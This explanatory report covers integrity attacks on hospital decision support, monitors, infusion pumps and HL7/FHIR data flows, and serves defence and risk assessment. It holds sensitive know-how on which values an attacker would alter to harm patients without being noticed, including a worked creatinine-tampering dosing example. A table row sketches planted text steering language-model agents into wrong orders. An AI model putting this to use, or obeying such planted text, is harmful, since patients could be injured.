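# Security vulnerabilities in hospital AI: how patient alerts and medication recommendations can be manipulated, and how to defend them

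## How patient data becomes an alert or a drug recommendation, and who might tamper with it

Clinical decision support is software that uses patient data to warn clinicians or to recommend tests, drugs or doses. Older forms catch prescribing errors, such as two drugs that should not be taken together. Newer forms include predictive AI built into the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main store of patient data and the place where clinicians write orders. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported having predictive AI in their EHR, according to ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy. Generative AI, which writes text, arrived later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* describes a survey of 2,174 hospitals in which 31.5% already had it in the EHR in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

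All this software depends on data from other machines and people, and cannot examine the patient itself. If someone changes the data, or the rules and models that process it, the result may be a wrong warning, a wrong dose or no warning, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Deliberately changing data or software in this way is called an integrity attack.

### From the bedside to the pump

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman comes into hospital with pneumonia. She takes digoxin, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. A bedside monitor measures her heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure, and sounds its own alarms. A nurse draws blood, and the laboratory's analyser measures her potassium at 2.9 millimoles per litre, below the normal minimum of about 3.5. Low potassium makes digoxin more dangerous, so her doctor needs the result soon.

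The potassium result leaves the laboratory as a message in HL7 v2, the older format that most hospital systems use to exchange results and orders. The message is a few lines of text, with labelled segments that identify the sending system, the patient and the test ordered, and give the value with its unit and normal range. According to figures from HL7, the body behind the standard, cited in the National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies*, 95% of US healthcare organisations used the format in 2024. The same tutorial notes that the format sets the order and structure of a message but leaves its transmission to the institutions at either end. Whether an intruder could read or alter the potassium result in transit therefore depends on how the hospital built its network.

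The laboratory system and the EHR often use the format in slightly different ways. An interface engine, a server that receives, translates and forwards messages between hospital systems, connects them. Healthcare IT Skills, a training site, explains that technicians configure the engine separately for each type of data. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists admissions, results and orders among the message types. An intruder who controls the engine could therefore reach far more data than one woman's potassium result.

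Once the result is in the EHR, other programs can fetch it through FHIR, the newer web-based standard for reading and writing health records. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models tools for working with a test FHIR server that held de-identified patient records. The models could read laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and clinical notes, and create new medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. FHIR supports all of these actions, but a hospital can grant a program far less access.

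Decision support software uses the patient's electronic health record (EHR) to show the doctor warnings or suggestions. The doctor orders an antibiotic and a potassium infusion, and a pharmacist checks both. The next steps vary between hospitals. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) describes how Parkview Health, an 11-hospital system in the American Midwest, connects its infusion pumps to the EHR. A nurse scans a barcode, the EHR sends the pharmacist-approved order to the pump, and the nurse reviews and accepts the settings on the pump's screen. The pump stores a drug library, a table of drugs and dose limits, and warns the nurse if the settings fall outside those limits. Afterwards, the pump sends a record of the infusion back to the EHR, where decision support uses it for later warnings and suggestions.

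In 2023 most US hospitals had not connected their pumps like this, and their nurses still typed in the settings. Connecting the pumps removes about 86% of the keystrokes, and at Parkview the rate of manual overrides (when a clinician dismisses an alert and continues) fell from 2.6% to 0.36%. But nurses no longer have to read the order closely enough to retype it. In *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes*, a manager at a US hospital says the nurse only has to "click and say, yes, I accept". This process protects well against typing errors, but only weakly against an order that was already wrong when it left the EHR.

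### Rules, risk models and language models

Suppose the doctor picks clarithromycin, an antibiotic that raises the level of digoxin in the blood. Software with a fixed rule looks up the two drugs in a table, finds an entry for the pair and shows a drug interaction warning. Other rules also use laboratory data. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives the example of software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin. A pharmacist can check such rules line by line. But the interaction warning fails if digoxin is missing from the woman's medication list or if the pair is missing from the table, and the potassium flag fails if 2.9 reached the record as 3.9.

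Her doctors also worry about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many hospitals check for it with a risk model, a statistical or machine-learning model that turns patient data into a probability. Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of EHRs, supplies one that recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the model's inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, procedures and the drugs the patient has received.

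This model consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it, using past patients' records, including those of the hospital that installs it. Nobody specified how it should respond to a falling blood pressure, and a clinician cannot check it by reading it. The alert threshold has no generally correct value either. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so an altered threshold would not look odd to someone who came across it.

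Language models, AI models that read and write text, are the third kind. The doctor might ask one for a summary of the woman's history and get back a paragraph that mentions the digoxin, notes the low potassium and suggests a different antibiotic. A system of roughly this type has run since 2025 at a university hospital in Brussels. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, set out what it takes in:

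- allergies, conditions, medications and immunisations from the EHR, through FHIR;
- up to 20 of the hospital's own notes and reports, within a limit of 50,000 characters;
- the ten most recent letters, consultations and imaging reports from other institutions, often as PDF files;
- the hospital's internal procedures, and medical literature.

In five months, 1,028 staff held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information or draft documents. Other tools read less. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* examines one at UC San Diego Health that summarised only discharge summaries and physicians' notes from emergency and outpatient visits. Epic's AI Charting, which went live in February 2026, also draws on speech. Healthcare Dive reported that it listens to the appointment, drafts the note and can suggest orders based on the conversation,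 so what the patient says can affect a recommendation. Seven organisations were using it when TechTarget published *Epic's AI Charting goes live*.

For an attacker, the three kinds of system differ mostly in who can tamper with their inputs. A rule uses a few coded fields and a table that few people are allowed to edit. A risk model uses dozens of measurements from many devices and people. A language model uses text from almost anyone who has ever written about the patient.

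### Why integrity attacks are hard to notice

The telecommunications company Verizon, which collects security incidents from almost a hundred contributors each year, defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information. Loss of confidentiality is data theft, which can do lasting damage to patients' privacy but doesn't change the values in their records, such as potassium levels. Loss of availability is an outage, most often caused by ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The FBI received reports of 460 ransomware attacks on US healthcare in 2025, more than on any other critical sector, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. During an outage, hospitals may have to divert ambulances and delay surgery, and patients can be harmed. But staff know that something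 is wrong and switch to paper records.

After an integrity attack, the screens work as usual. A doctor who sees a falsified potassium level of 3.9 has no reason to call the laboratory, because the number looks normal.

The ordinary errors of decision support also help hide tampering. At the setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, Epic's model misses the other 40%, so an alert that an attacker suppressed would look like a normal miss. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, only 13% to 26% of the hospital stays the model flagged involved sepsis, or one in every four to eight. A fabricated alert would hardly stand out among so many false ones. Hospitals also deliberately silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

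An accidental fault at Parkview suggests how slowly problems in the data path can be recognized. After software upgrades, the EHR stopped filling in the infusion rate on the pumps. Nurses saw the empty field and reported it, but the hospital dismissed the upgrades as a cause until pump logs showed 80 to 90 failures over two months and then more than 900 in two weeks. A plausible but wrong rate would have prompted fewer reports than an empty field.

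Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues estimate in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that attacks on a model's training data would commonly take six to twelve months to detect. They based this estimate on hypothetical scenarios, and no one has measured the detection time in a hospital.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) counts 1,492 healthcare incidents, of which 1,438 involved confirmed disclosure of data. Theft clearly accounts for most of what hospitals find. The count is a much weaker guide to how often someone alters a record, because it leaves out alterations that nobody notices.

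### What an attacker can achieve

An attacker can try to influence care through decision support in four ways. The first is to suppress an alert, so that the woman gets clarithromycin on top of digoxin and no warning appears. The second is to fabricate an alert. A false sepsis warning, for example, might lead staff to give intravenous fluids that a patient with a weak heart tolerates badly. The third is to change a recommendation, so that the software proposes the wrong drug or dose. The fourth is to flood staff with alerts until they stop reading them, which takes less precision than the others because clinicians already override many genuine warnings.

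The FDA guidance describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. It can lead to errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt came. The bias grows when time is short. Fabricated alerts and changed recommendations rely on errors of commission, which is a disadvantage for the attacker because a trained person sees them and may doubt them, while a suppressed alert gives the clinician nothing to doubt. Flooding is the easiest of the four to detect, and at its worst it resembles an alert system outage.

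### Who might do it

Outside criminals are the most frequent intruders. Verizon attributes 81% of healthcare breaches to external actors and finds a financial motive in 99%. Exploited software flaws account for 20% of breaches, phishing for 14% and abuse of stolen passwords for 11%. An intruder who reaches the EHR may be able to alter records as well as copy them, as researchers have demonstrated in tests on the open-source record system OpenEMR. Secretly changing a value such as a potassium level earns a criminal nothing, with the plausible exception of extortion, in which the criminal tells the hospital that some of its records are wrong and sells it the list.

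States are more patient than criminals and have other aims. Espionage appears in only 2% of the healthcare breaches in Verizon's data, but state activity and crime overlap. Think Global Health describes ransomware gangs that China, Iran, North Korea and Russia support directly or indirectly. A state might want to harm one prominent patient or make a population distrust its hospitals, but both motives are conjecture, and neither comes from a documented attack on decision support.

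Insiders can tamper with data without breaking in. Abtahi and colleagues name radiology technicians, pathology staff, record-keeping personnel, data analysts and research coordinators, all of whom can add or edit data as part of their jobs. The motives they consider include personal gain, sabotage and a wish to harm particular groups of patients. Verizon attributes 19% of healthcare breaches to insiders, but that figure includes honest mistakes, a chronic problem in this sector, so the share caused by malicious insiders is lower.

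A vendor with a commercial motive has better access than any other potential tamperer, because it writes the rules and ships them to every customer. Practice Fusion, a US health records company, took money from an opioid maker to build an alert that encouraged opioid prescriptions. A firewall would not have stopped this, because the vendor was authorized to make the change and delivered it through the normal channel.

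Patients can usually influence only their own records, through what they tell the doctor, the documents they bring and the messages they send. Their likely motives are small and personal, such as getting a controlled drug or a faster appointment. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an attack in which paid fake patients recite scripted histories to AI note-takers, corrupting a hospital's data on a large scale. They put the cost at $50,000 to $200,000, but they know of no precedent and rate their confidence as low.

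The remaining group is suppliers, the firms that provide laboratory software, drug databases, cloud services and pretrained AI models. A supplier will more often be a victim than a culprit, with criminals or a state using its software to reach its customers. Third parties played some part in 32% of the healthcare breaches in Verizon's data. Suppliers are attractive targets because one attack can reach many customers. Abtahi and colleagues project that one corrupted medical AI model could affect 50 to 200 institutions. Ordinary software flaws spread in the same way. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reports Google's claim that its Gemini 4 Argon model found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide, but does not name the vendor. The flaw exposed sensitive data, so the finding concerns confidentiality, and it is a discovered weakness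 rather than a known attack on patients.

Each adversary's options depend on where they can reach the data. The table starts with the bedside devices and ends with the staff who act on the output. An agent (seventh row) is a language model that can use tools, for example to search a record or place an order.

| Point of attack | What the attacker needs | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside monitors and alarms | Access to the device or its local network | False readings; suppressed or fabricated alarms |
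| Messages and records | A foothold on the hospital network, or a flaw in the interface engine or EHR | Wrong results or orders under a patient's name |
| Alert rules, drug tables and drug libraries | An administrator's or vendor's rights | Suppressed alerts or changed recommendations for many patients |
| Inputs to a risk model | Control over some of the patient's data | A score on the wrong side of the alert threshold |
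| Training data | A way to add or alter records before the model learns from them | Lasting errors, perhaps only for certain patients |
| Text that a language model reads | A way to get text into a note, document or reference source | A misleading summary or recommendation |
| Agents | Influence over what the agent reads, plus its permission to write orders | A wrong order or renewal |
| Clinicians' and pharmacists' attention | A way to trigger many alerts, or to make a wrong one look routine | Staff dismiss a real warning or accept a false one |

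## False readings and silenced alarms at the bedside

Too much digoxin can slow the heart dangerously, so the low-heart-rate alarm matters most for the woman with pneumonia. That alarm depends on a short series of steps inside and around her bedside monitor. Researchers have interfered with several of those steps in tests, but nobody has documented such an attack on a patient.

### From a heartbeat to an alarm

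Electrodes on a patient's chest pick up a small voltage that jumps with every heartbeat. The monitor's software measures the time between jumps and converts it into a heart rate, so one beat every 0.75 seconds becomes 80 beats per minute. A clip on the patient's finger shines light through the tissue, and the monitor estimates blood oxygen from how much comes through. A cuff measures blood pressure at intervals.

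The monitor then compares each number with stored values called alarm limits. If a nurse has set the heart rate limits at 50 and 120, a rate of 38 sounds the alarm. Staff adjust the limits for individual patients, because a rate that is worrying in one person is normal in another. If someone changed the lower limit from 50 to 30, a monitor working as designed would stay silent at 38.

The monitor also sends its readings to a central station, usually at the nurses' desk, where one person can watch many patients. Forescout's *MDHex Vulnerability* describes a widely used model, GE's CIC Pro, which shows readings from all the connected monitors in real time. Staff can also use the station to admit patients, synchronise the monitors' clocks and set their alarm limits, so it sends settings to the monitors as well as receiving their readings.

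The monitor and the station each need to authenticate the other's messages, which means checking who sent them. Without authentication, an intruder on the same network may be able to send false readings to the station or new limits to the monitor. An intruder who replaces the monitor's software does not need to forge messages, because that software produces the number on the screen and controls when the alarm sounds.

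### A false heart rate at the nurses' desk

*80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds*, published by the security company McAfee in 2018, describes an attack on patient-monitor readings. The company's researchers bought a bedside monitor and a matching central station on eBay. Both dated from around 2004, but several local hospitals confirmed that they still used these models. The researchers used a simulator that cost less than $100 to supply the heartbeat. The two devices exchanged readings without encryption, and the station had no reliable way to tell a real monitor from an imitation.

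In the first test, the researchers replaced the monitor with a small computer that reported a steady 80 beats per minute. The swap briefly interrupted the signal, but Shaun Nordeck, a doctor who advised the team, thought staff would probably ignore this because patients often dislodge an electrode when they move or change clothes. Removing the monitor also removed its alarm, so a patient who deteriorated would have set off no alarm in the room or at the desk.

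In the second test, the researchers left the monitor in place and replaced its readings on the way to the central station. The station showed a heart rate of 180 while the bedside screen still showed the true one. A nurse in the room could have seen the discrepancy, but central stations are meant to spare nurses from checking each room repeatedly. Nordeck expected that a doctor who saw a brief, recurring false rhythm would order a separate heart tracing. A normal tracing would not rule out the rhythm, because intermittent rhythms often fail to show up on one. The doctor might then rely on the station's printout and give the patient drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

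The attacker would need to be on the same network as the devices and understand how they communicate. The researchers used old equipment in a laboratory and reported their findings to the manufacturer. They recommended using encryption and authentication, and isolating the monitoring network from the rest of the hospital.

The effect of such an attack on decision support depends on which copy of the reading the software gets. If the EHR takes vital signs from the network after the attacker has altered them, a sepsis model would calculate its score from the false heart rate. A falsely normal rate could keep the score below the alert threshold, and a falsely fast one could push it above. If a nurse instead types in the numbers from the bedside screen, the model gets the true values, but automatic transfer removes this human check.

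### Alarm limits on GE's central stations

In January 2020 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published six flaws in GE patient-monitoring equipment: central stations, servers that collect readings from wireless monitors, and some bedside monitors. CyberMDX, a security firm now part of Forescout, had reported them to GE the previous September. According to CISA's *GE CARESCAPE, ApexPro, and Clinical Information Center systems*, the flaws included built-in passwords, a remote keyboard function that required no password, and weaknesses in how the devices accepted software updates. Forescout adds that devices across whole product lines shared credentials, so those taken from one unit would work on others.

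An attacker could use these flaws to change alarm limits, silence some alarms, or cause false ones. Five of the six flaws received the maximum severity score of 10, which reflects how little an attacker needs once they can reach the device. Reaching it is harder, because GE specifies separate networks for its monitoring equipment. If the network is properly isolated, the attacker would need physical access. If a hospital has configured the isolation badly, an intruder elsewhere in its systems might be able to reach the equipment.

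GE told hospitals to check this isolation and change default passwords, and it began work on software patches. It knew of no attack in clinical use and no injury. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Certain GE Healthcare Clinical Information Central Stations* (2020) also reported no known adverse events, but warned that the devices might treat an attack as normal network communication, in which case existing security measures would not detect it. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that no careful attack has ever occurred.

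Changing an alarm limit does less damage to other software than changing a reading. If the woman's heart rate fell to 38 and the alarm stayed silent, the EHR would still receive the 38, and a program that checks vital signs there could still produce a warning, but it might come too late. Epic's sepsis model, for instance, recalculates only every fifteen minutes and was not built to catch a failing heart rhythm.

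### The Contec CMS8000

The most serious recent case concerns the CMS8000, a monitor from the Chinese company Contec used in hospitals, clinics and homes in the United States and the European Union. Resellers sell it under other names, including the Epsimed MN-120. CISA and the FDA issued warnings about it on 30 January 2025.

CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) describes a function in the monitor's built-in software that tries to reach a fixed internet address. If it finds the expected files there, it copies them over the monitor's own without checking who made them or recording what it replaced. Anyone in control of that address could take over the monitor, and the hospital would have no way of knowing which software it was running. CISA found the function in all three software versions it examined, while checking Contec's attempt to fix a flaw that an outside researcher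 had reported. Public records assign the address to a university with no apparent link to the device. CISA saw the monitor try to connect but saw no exchange with the university.

The monitor also sent patient data to the same address, though this leak alone would not change a reading. When CISA tested the monitor on a simulated network with an invented patient, it began sending the data as soon as it had started up.

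CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* (2025) describes a third flaw, a memory error that could let an attacker on the network run code on the monitor without a password and without anyone touching the device. The attacker could exploit all the vulnerable monitors on a shared network at the same time.

Security researchers disagree about whether "backdoor" is the right word. In *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, the security company Claroty argues that careless design is more likely. Contec prints the address in its manuals and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central station. If a hospital doesn't do this, the monitor looks for updates on the public internet instead of on that station. Claroty could start the update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it was booting, which would be an unusual design for a deliberate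 backdoor.

CISA had thought the function was very unlikely to be an ordinary update mechanism, because it lacked the file checks and version records that such mechanisms normally have. In February 2025 the agency revised its advisory to say that the function starts when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu. That fits Claroty's account, although CISA still classes the function as hidden and says it could serve as a backdoor. The printed manuals are good evidence against a deliberate plot. Intent matters less to a hospital, since CISA and Claroty agree that the function would install a stranger's files.

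The attacker would not have to press the button, because a technician who began a routine update could set off the same process if the attacker controlled or could impersonate the address. Claroty had demonstrated the attack on stage in 2022, more than two years before the official warnings. Its researchers took over a monitor, made it show false vital signs and, in another version, locked it with ransomware.

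Contec sent CISA two trial repairs in late 2024, but neither fixed the problem. The second switched off the network connection at start-up, but the suspect function switched it back on. With no working patch, the FDA advised hospitals to unplug the network cable and disable any wireless connection, and to stop using monitors that staff relied on for remote viewing. A patch became available in July 2025, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025). It removes all networking, so the monitor still measures and displays vital signs, but only for someone in the room. Hospitals have to request the patch from Contec, and installing it takes specialised expertise.

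Neither agency knew of an attack that used these flaws, and the FDA knew of no injuries or deaths. The FDA advised clinicians to check whether the numbers on the screen matched the patient's condition.

That advice addresses the main difference from the McAfee test. Claroty found that the CMS8000 can send readings both to a central station and, over HL7, to other hospital systems. An attacker who controls the monitor could therefore show the same false heart rate to the nurse at the bedside and the nurse at the desk, and send it to the sepsis model. Comparing the screens would not reveal the error, so someone would have to take the woman's pulse by hand or connect her to a different monitor. A patched CMS8000 sends no readings at all, so software that used to receive them has to rely on what staff enter.

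### What the drug library protects

An infusion pump can harm a patient without first misleading a clinician. The woman is receiving potassium through one, and potassium can stop the heart if it enters the blood too fast.

The pump's drug library is the main automatic safeguard against a wrong setting. *McAfee Enterprise ATR Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Globally Used B. Braun Infusion Pump* (McKee and Laulheret, 2021) explains that the library contains drugs, their standard concentrations, and soft and hard dose limits. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but a hard limit blocks the setting. If a nurse types 100 instead of the ordered 10, a well-chosen hard limit prevents the infusion from starting.

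If an attacker raises that limit, the change alone doesn't cause a wrong dose, and it may go unnoticed for months. But if a nurse then makes the typing error, or a tampered order arrives from the EHR, the pump will accept it without a warning. A false concentration would cause harm sooner. If the library lists a drug at half its real strength, a pump that calculates the flow from that figure will deliver twice the intended dose unless the nurse notices that the label on the bag shows a different concentration.

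### Hospira's pumps

Public concern about drug libraries began in 2015 with the American manufacturer Hospira. The researcher Billy Rios had found that its LifeCare PCA pump, which lets patients give themselves doses of painkiller, did not properly check who was sending it data or whether the data was genuine. According to CISA's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities* (2015), officials had been working on the problem with the company since May 2014. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted *Wired*'s account that anyone on the hospital's network, even a patient, could load a library with different limits.

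Hospira accepted that an outsider could modify the library, the software and the settings, but said that nobody could operate the pump remotely because a clinician had to stand at the device and enter the dose, SecurityWeek reported. That describes the pump fairly but only partly answers the problem, because the limits exist to catch a wrong dose entered by the clinician. Hospira had prepared a corrected version, which was then awaiting FDA review. Rios found similar flaws in another Hospira pump, the Plum A+, according to ICS-CERT's *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities*.

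Hospira's Symbiq pump was worse because an intruder could control the device itself. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2015) relayed an FDA alert that an unauthorised user could reach the Symbiq through a hospital network and change the dose it delivered. According to CISA's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015), the intruder would have to combine the new flaw with earlier ones. The FDA knew of no adverse events or unauthorised access in a healthcare setting, but it strongly encouraged hospitals to move to other pumps as soon as possible. Hospira had already stopped selling the Symbiq for unrelated reasons. Lincoln Daily News reported that the company offered an update to close the network openings on pumps still in use, but that third parties were still selling the model.

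### A doubled dose on a normal screen

McKee and Laulheret went further in 2021 with a B. Braun pump, the Infusomat Space, and the docking station that connects up to four of these pumps to the network. They first planned to alter the drug library, but gave up the idea because the changes would have appeared on the screen, where nurses check the drug and rate against the order before and just after starting an infusion.

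Researchers changed a pump's internal calibration value, which staff never see. In their demonstration, the pump delivered twice the intended amount while the display showed nothing unusual. The pump gives an audible and visible notice when its configuration changes, but the researchers found they could clear it before anyone used the pump again.

B. Braun's engineers built safety checks into the pump. A second processor monitors the first, and the pump repeatedly verifies its stored data with checksums, numbers calculated from the data that reveal accidental corruption. But an attacker who changes the data can calculate a matching checksum. Only a cryptographic signature would have shown that the data came from an authorised source, and the critical files had none. The pump's internal connection had also been designed for trusted parts and maintenance equipment. Later models connected it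 to a Wi-Fi module, which let devices on the hospital network reach functions that had once required physical access.

B. Braun (2021) listed four conditions for an attack on a pump:

- the pump is connected to a network;
- the attacker has access to that network;
- the attacker aims this specific attack at that specific device;
- the pump is switched off or in standby.

The company stressed that nobody could change a running infusion, and the researchers agreed. The woman's current potassium drip would therefore be safe, but the next one might not be. McKee and Laulheret thought the conditions gave little protection, since pumps stand idle between patients and hospitals are open to the public. They overstate how easy it is to get from the lobby to the right network, but pumps do stand idle, and an attacker can wait until one does.

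B. Braun had received no reports of exploitation or related incidents. It said the problem affected a small number of devices with older software, but McKee, Povolny and Laulheret (2021) wrote in *Overmedicated* that hospitals still used the vulnerable versions widely. Neither gave a count. The researchers also warned that the version current at the time blocked only the first step of the attack, so a new flaw in the network module could make the later steps possible again. B. Braun later released further updates for its docking stations and wireless modules, which CISA's *B. Braun Infusomat Space Large Volume Pump (Update A)* (2021) lists as mitigating the reported flaws.

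A nurse can check a pump independently by counting the drops, but a doubled rate may not be obvious to the eye. Software would do no better, because after an attack like this one, a connected pump would presumably send the EHR the false dose shown on the pump's screen. Decision support would then combine that dose with a true laboratory result. If the woman's potassium came back far above normal, the record would point to kidney failure or a laboratory error, and nothing in it would point to the pump. A blood test can at least reveal excess potassium, but with a sedative, the first sign might be that the patient is hard to wake.

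### Newer advisories

CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* lists ten medical advisories between 20 March and 21 August 2025. Nine concern software for storing or viewing medical images, and the tenth concerns Medtronic's MyCareLink monitor, a home unit that relays data from implanted heart devices to the patient's clinic. None concerns an infusion pump.

CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* (2025) describes how two researchers found that the monitor stored its files unencrypted and had a built-in account with an empty password. An attacker would need physical access to the monitor to read or modify its files or interfere with its functions. CISA had received no reports of exploitation. Medtronic rated the risk as low and began sending automatic updates in June 2025, so patients mainly had to keep the monitor plugged in and connected. The company also advised patients to use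 only monitors supplied by a clinic or by Medtronic. This guards against the most plausible route for tampering, a second-hand unit altered before the patient received it. Such a unit could send false heart data to clinic software, with no nurse nearby to compare the data with the patient.

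## Altered messages and records between hospital systems

A doctor may see a wrong number even when the laboratory analyser measures correctly. The woman's potassium result of 2.9 passes through the laboratory system, the interface engine and the EHR before any software checks it against her digoxin. Someone who controls one of these systems could change the result. Researchers have found serious flaws in a widely used interface engine and a widely used record system, and attackers have exploited some of them. The published accounts of those attacks describe ransomware, stolen passwords and backdoors, but no changed test results.

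### How a laboratory result travels

An event triggers each HL7 v2 message. When a technician approves the potassium result, for example, the laboratory system sends a message to the interface engine. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* (Tiwari, Jha and colleagues, 2026) links the format's wide adoption to this event-driven design and to the freedom hospitals have to omit optional segments and customise a lot locally.

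The message's labelled segments are plain text, with vertical bars between fields. In the sample message in *Semantic Enrichment of Streaming Healthcare Data* (2019), the observation segment gives a value of 182 milligrams per decilitre for a patient called Eve E. The engine returns a short acknowledgement with a code for accepted, error or rejected. It then converts the result to the format the EHR requires and sends it on, and the EHR files the value under the patient's number.

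Nothing in this exchange proves who wrote the message. The sender's name is ordinary text, which an attacker can fake. Nothing in the message would reveal that someone had changed 2.9 to 3.9, either. The acknowledgement confirms only that a message arrived, not that the EHR filed the value the laboratory measured.

According to *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the format's only security feature is an optional message segment, available since version 2.6, that contains a user's login credentials. This helps to establish who sent the message, but not whether its contents have been changed. Hospitals have to provide all other protection themselves.

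Hospitals usually do this with TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages. It lets computers check each other's identity and detect changes to data in transit, but it protects each connection separately. The interface engine has to decrypt the potassium result to translate it, so a hospital that encrypts the connections on both sides still has to trust the engine. Closing that gap would require signed messages, which are rare and awkward to combine with an engine that has to rewrite them.

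Brüggemann and colleagues scanned the internet in October 2025 for systems that answered in HL7 v2 and found 917 endpoints, meaning addresses at which a program accepts connections. They sent each one a read-only query about an invented patient, Mr. Spock. None of the endpoints showed any sign of using the login segment, only two supported TLS, and 14 appeared to check the names of the sending or receiving system.

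HL7 v2 is mainly for sending new data to other systems, so Brüggemann and colleagues assume that an outsider could alter data at almost all of these endpoints. They did not test this because a successful test might have changed a real patient's record. The assumption is reasonable, but the number of patients at risk could be small because the researchers could not tell hospital systems from test systems and decoys. When they wrote to the operators of exposed medical systems of all kinds, 13 of the 26 who replied volunteered that their system was a decoy.

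The researchers also ran their own decoy for nine months. It received 3,425 requests in DICOM, the standard for medical images, but none in HL7 v2 or FHIR. Nobody seems to be searching the internet for HL7 v2 or FHIR systems on a large scale. The decoy could not detect intruders already inside a hospital's network, where HL7 v2 messages are supposed to stay.

Leaving internal hospital messages unencrypted is defensible because TLS relies on certificates that expire, and an expired certificate can cut the connection between two medical systems without warning. A missing potassium result can also endanger a patient. Brüggemann and colleagues accept that encryption inside the hospital may not be worth this risk, but the argument depends on keeping the internal network separate from intruders. Their scan found hundreds of endpoints where that separation had apparently failed.

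### What FHIR permissions add

FHIR uses ordinary web technology, so a hospital can protect it with the same tools used to protect websites. The standard does not require any of these tools, but it offers guidance on encryption, access control and audit logs. A companion method called SMART on FHIR handles permissions.

SMART on FHIR builds on OAuth 2, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. A program requests access from the hospital's authorisation server and receives a token, a temporary digital pass that lists what the program may do. A dosing tool, for example, might get permission to read laboratory results and body weights but not to write orders. The FHIR server should check the token on every request.

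This improves on HL7 v2 because the server can refuse programs it doesn't recognise and limit what the others can do. The hospital still has to choose sensible permissions, and the server has to enforce them. Anyone who steals a token gets its permissions, which matters most when the token belongs to an agent with write access.

The scan by Brüggemann and colleagues shows that operators do this work unevenly. They found 242 FHIR endpoints with patient data that anyone could reach without logging in, while another 280 rejected their requests for lack of credentials. The open endpoints held about 2.1 million patient entries, though some may be duplicates or test data. Three of these endpoints advertised a login method but evidently did not enforce it. The researchers requested only patient counts and never tried to write anything, so they demonstrated that data was exposed but not that it could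 be altered.

Permissions also can't show whether a stored value is true. If a tampered HL7 v2 message has put a false potassium value of 3.9 in the EHR, FHIR will still deliver that value to an authorised program over an encrypted connection.

### A false creatinine and a correct calculation

In a second hypothetical case, one wrong number could harm a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a blood clot in his leg. His doctor wants to treat the clot with enoxaparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The kidneys remove enoxaparin, so it builds up in patients whose kidneys work poorly and can cause serious bleeding.

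Dosing software can estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys filter out of the blood. The Cockcroft–Gault formula gives the creatinine clearance, roughly the volume of blood the kidneys clear each minute. For a man, it is:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

Age is in years, weight in kilograms, creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and the result in millilitres per minute. The laboratory measures this man's creatinine at 2.5, well above the normal maximum of about 1.3. His clearance is therefore 70 × 72 / (72 × 2.5), or 28 mL/min.

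A common enoxaparin dose for treating a clot is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours. When creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min, the label reduces this to 1 mg per kilogram once a day, so the man should get 72 mg a day.

If someone changes the stored creatinine from 2.5 to 1.0, the formula gives 70 × 72 / (72 × 1.0), or 70 mL/min, and the software recommends 72 mg every 12 hours. That is twice the right daily dose for a man with such poor kidney function. An engineer who tested the software would find no fault in it, because the formula and the limit are both correct.

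A smaller change would be enough. This man's weight of 72 cancels the 72 in the formula, so his clearance is 70 divided by his creatinine, and it crosses the limit at a creatinine of about 2.33.

| Stored creatinine (mg/dL) | Calculated clearance (mL/min) | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (true value) | 28 | 72 mg once a day |
| 2.3 | 30.4 | 72 mg every 12 hours |
| 1.0 | 70 | 72 mg every 12 hours |

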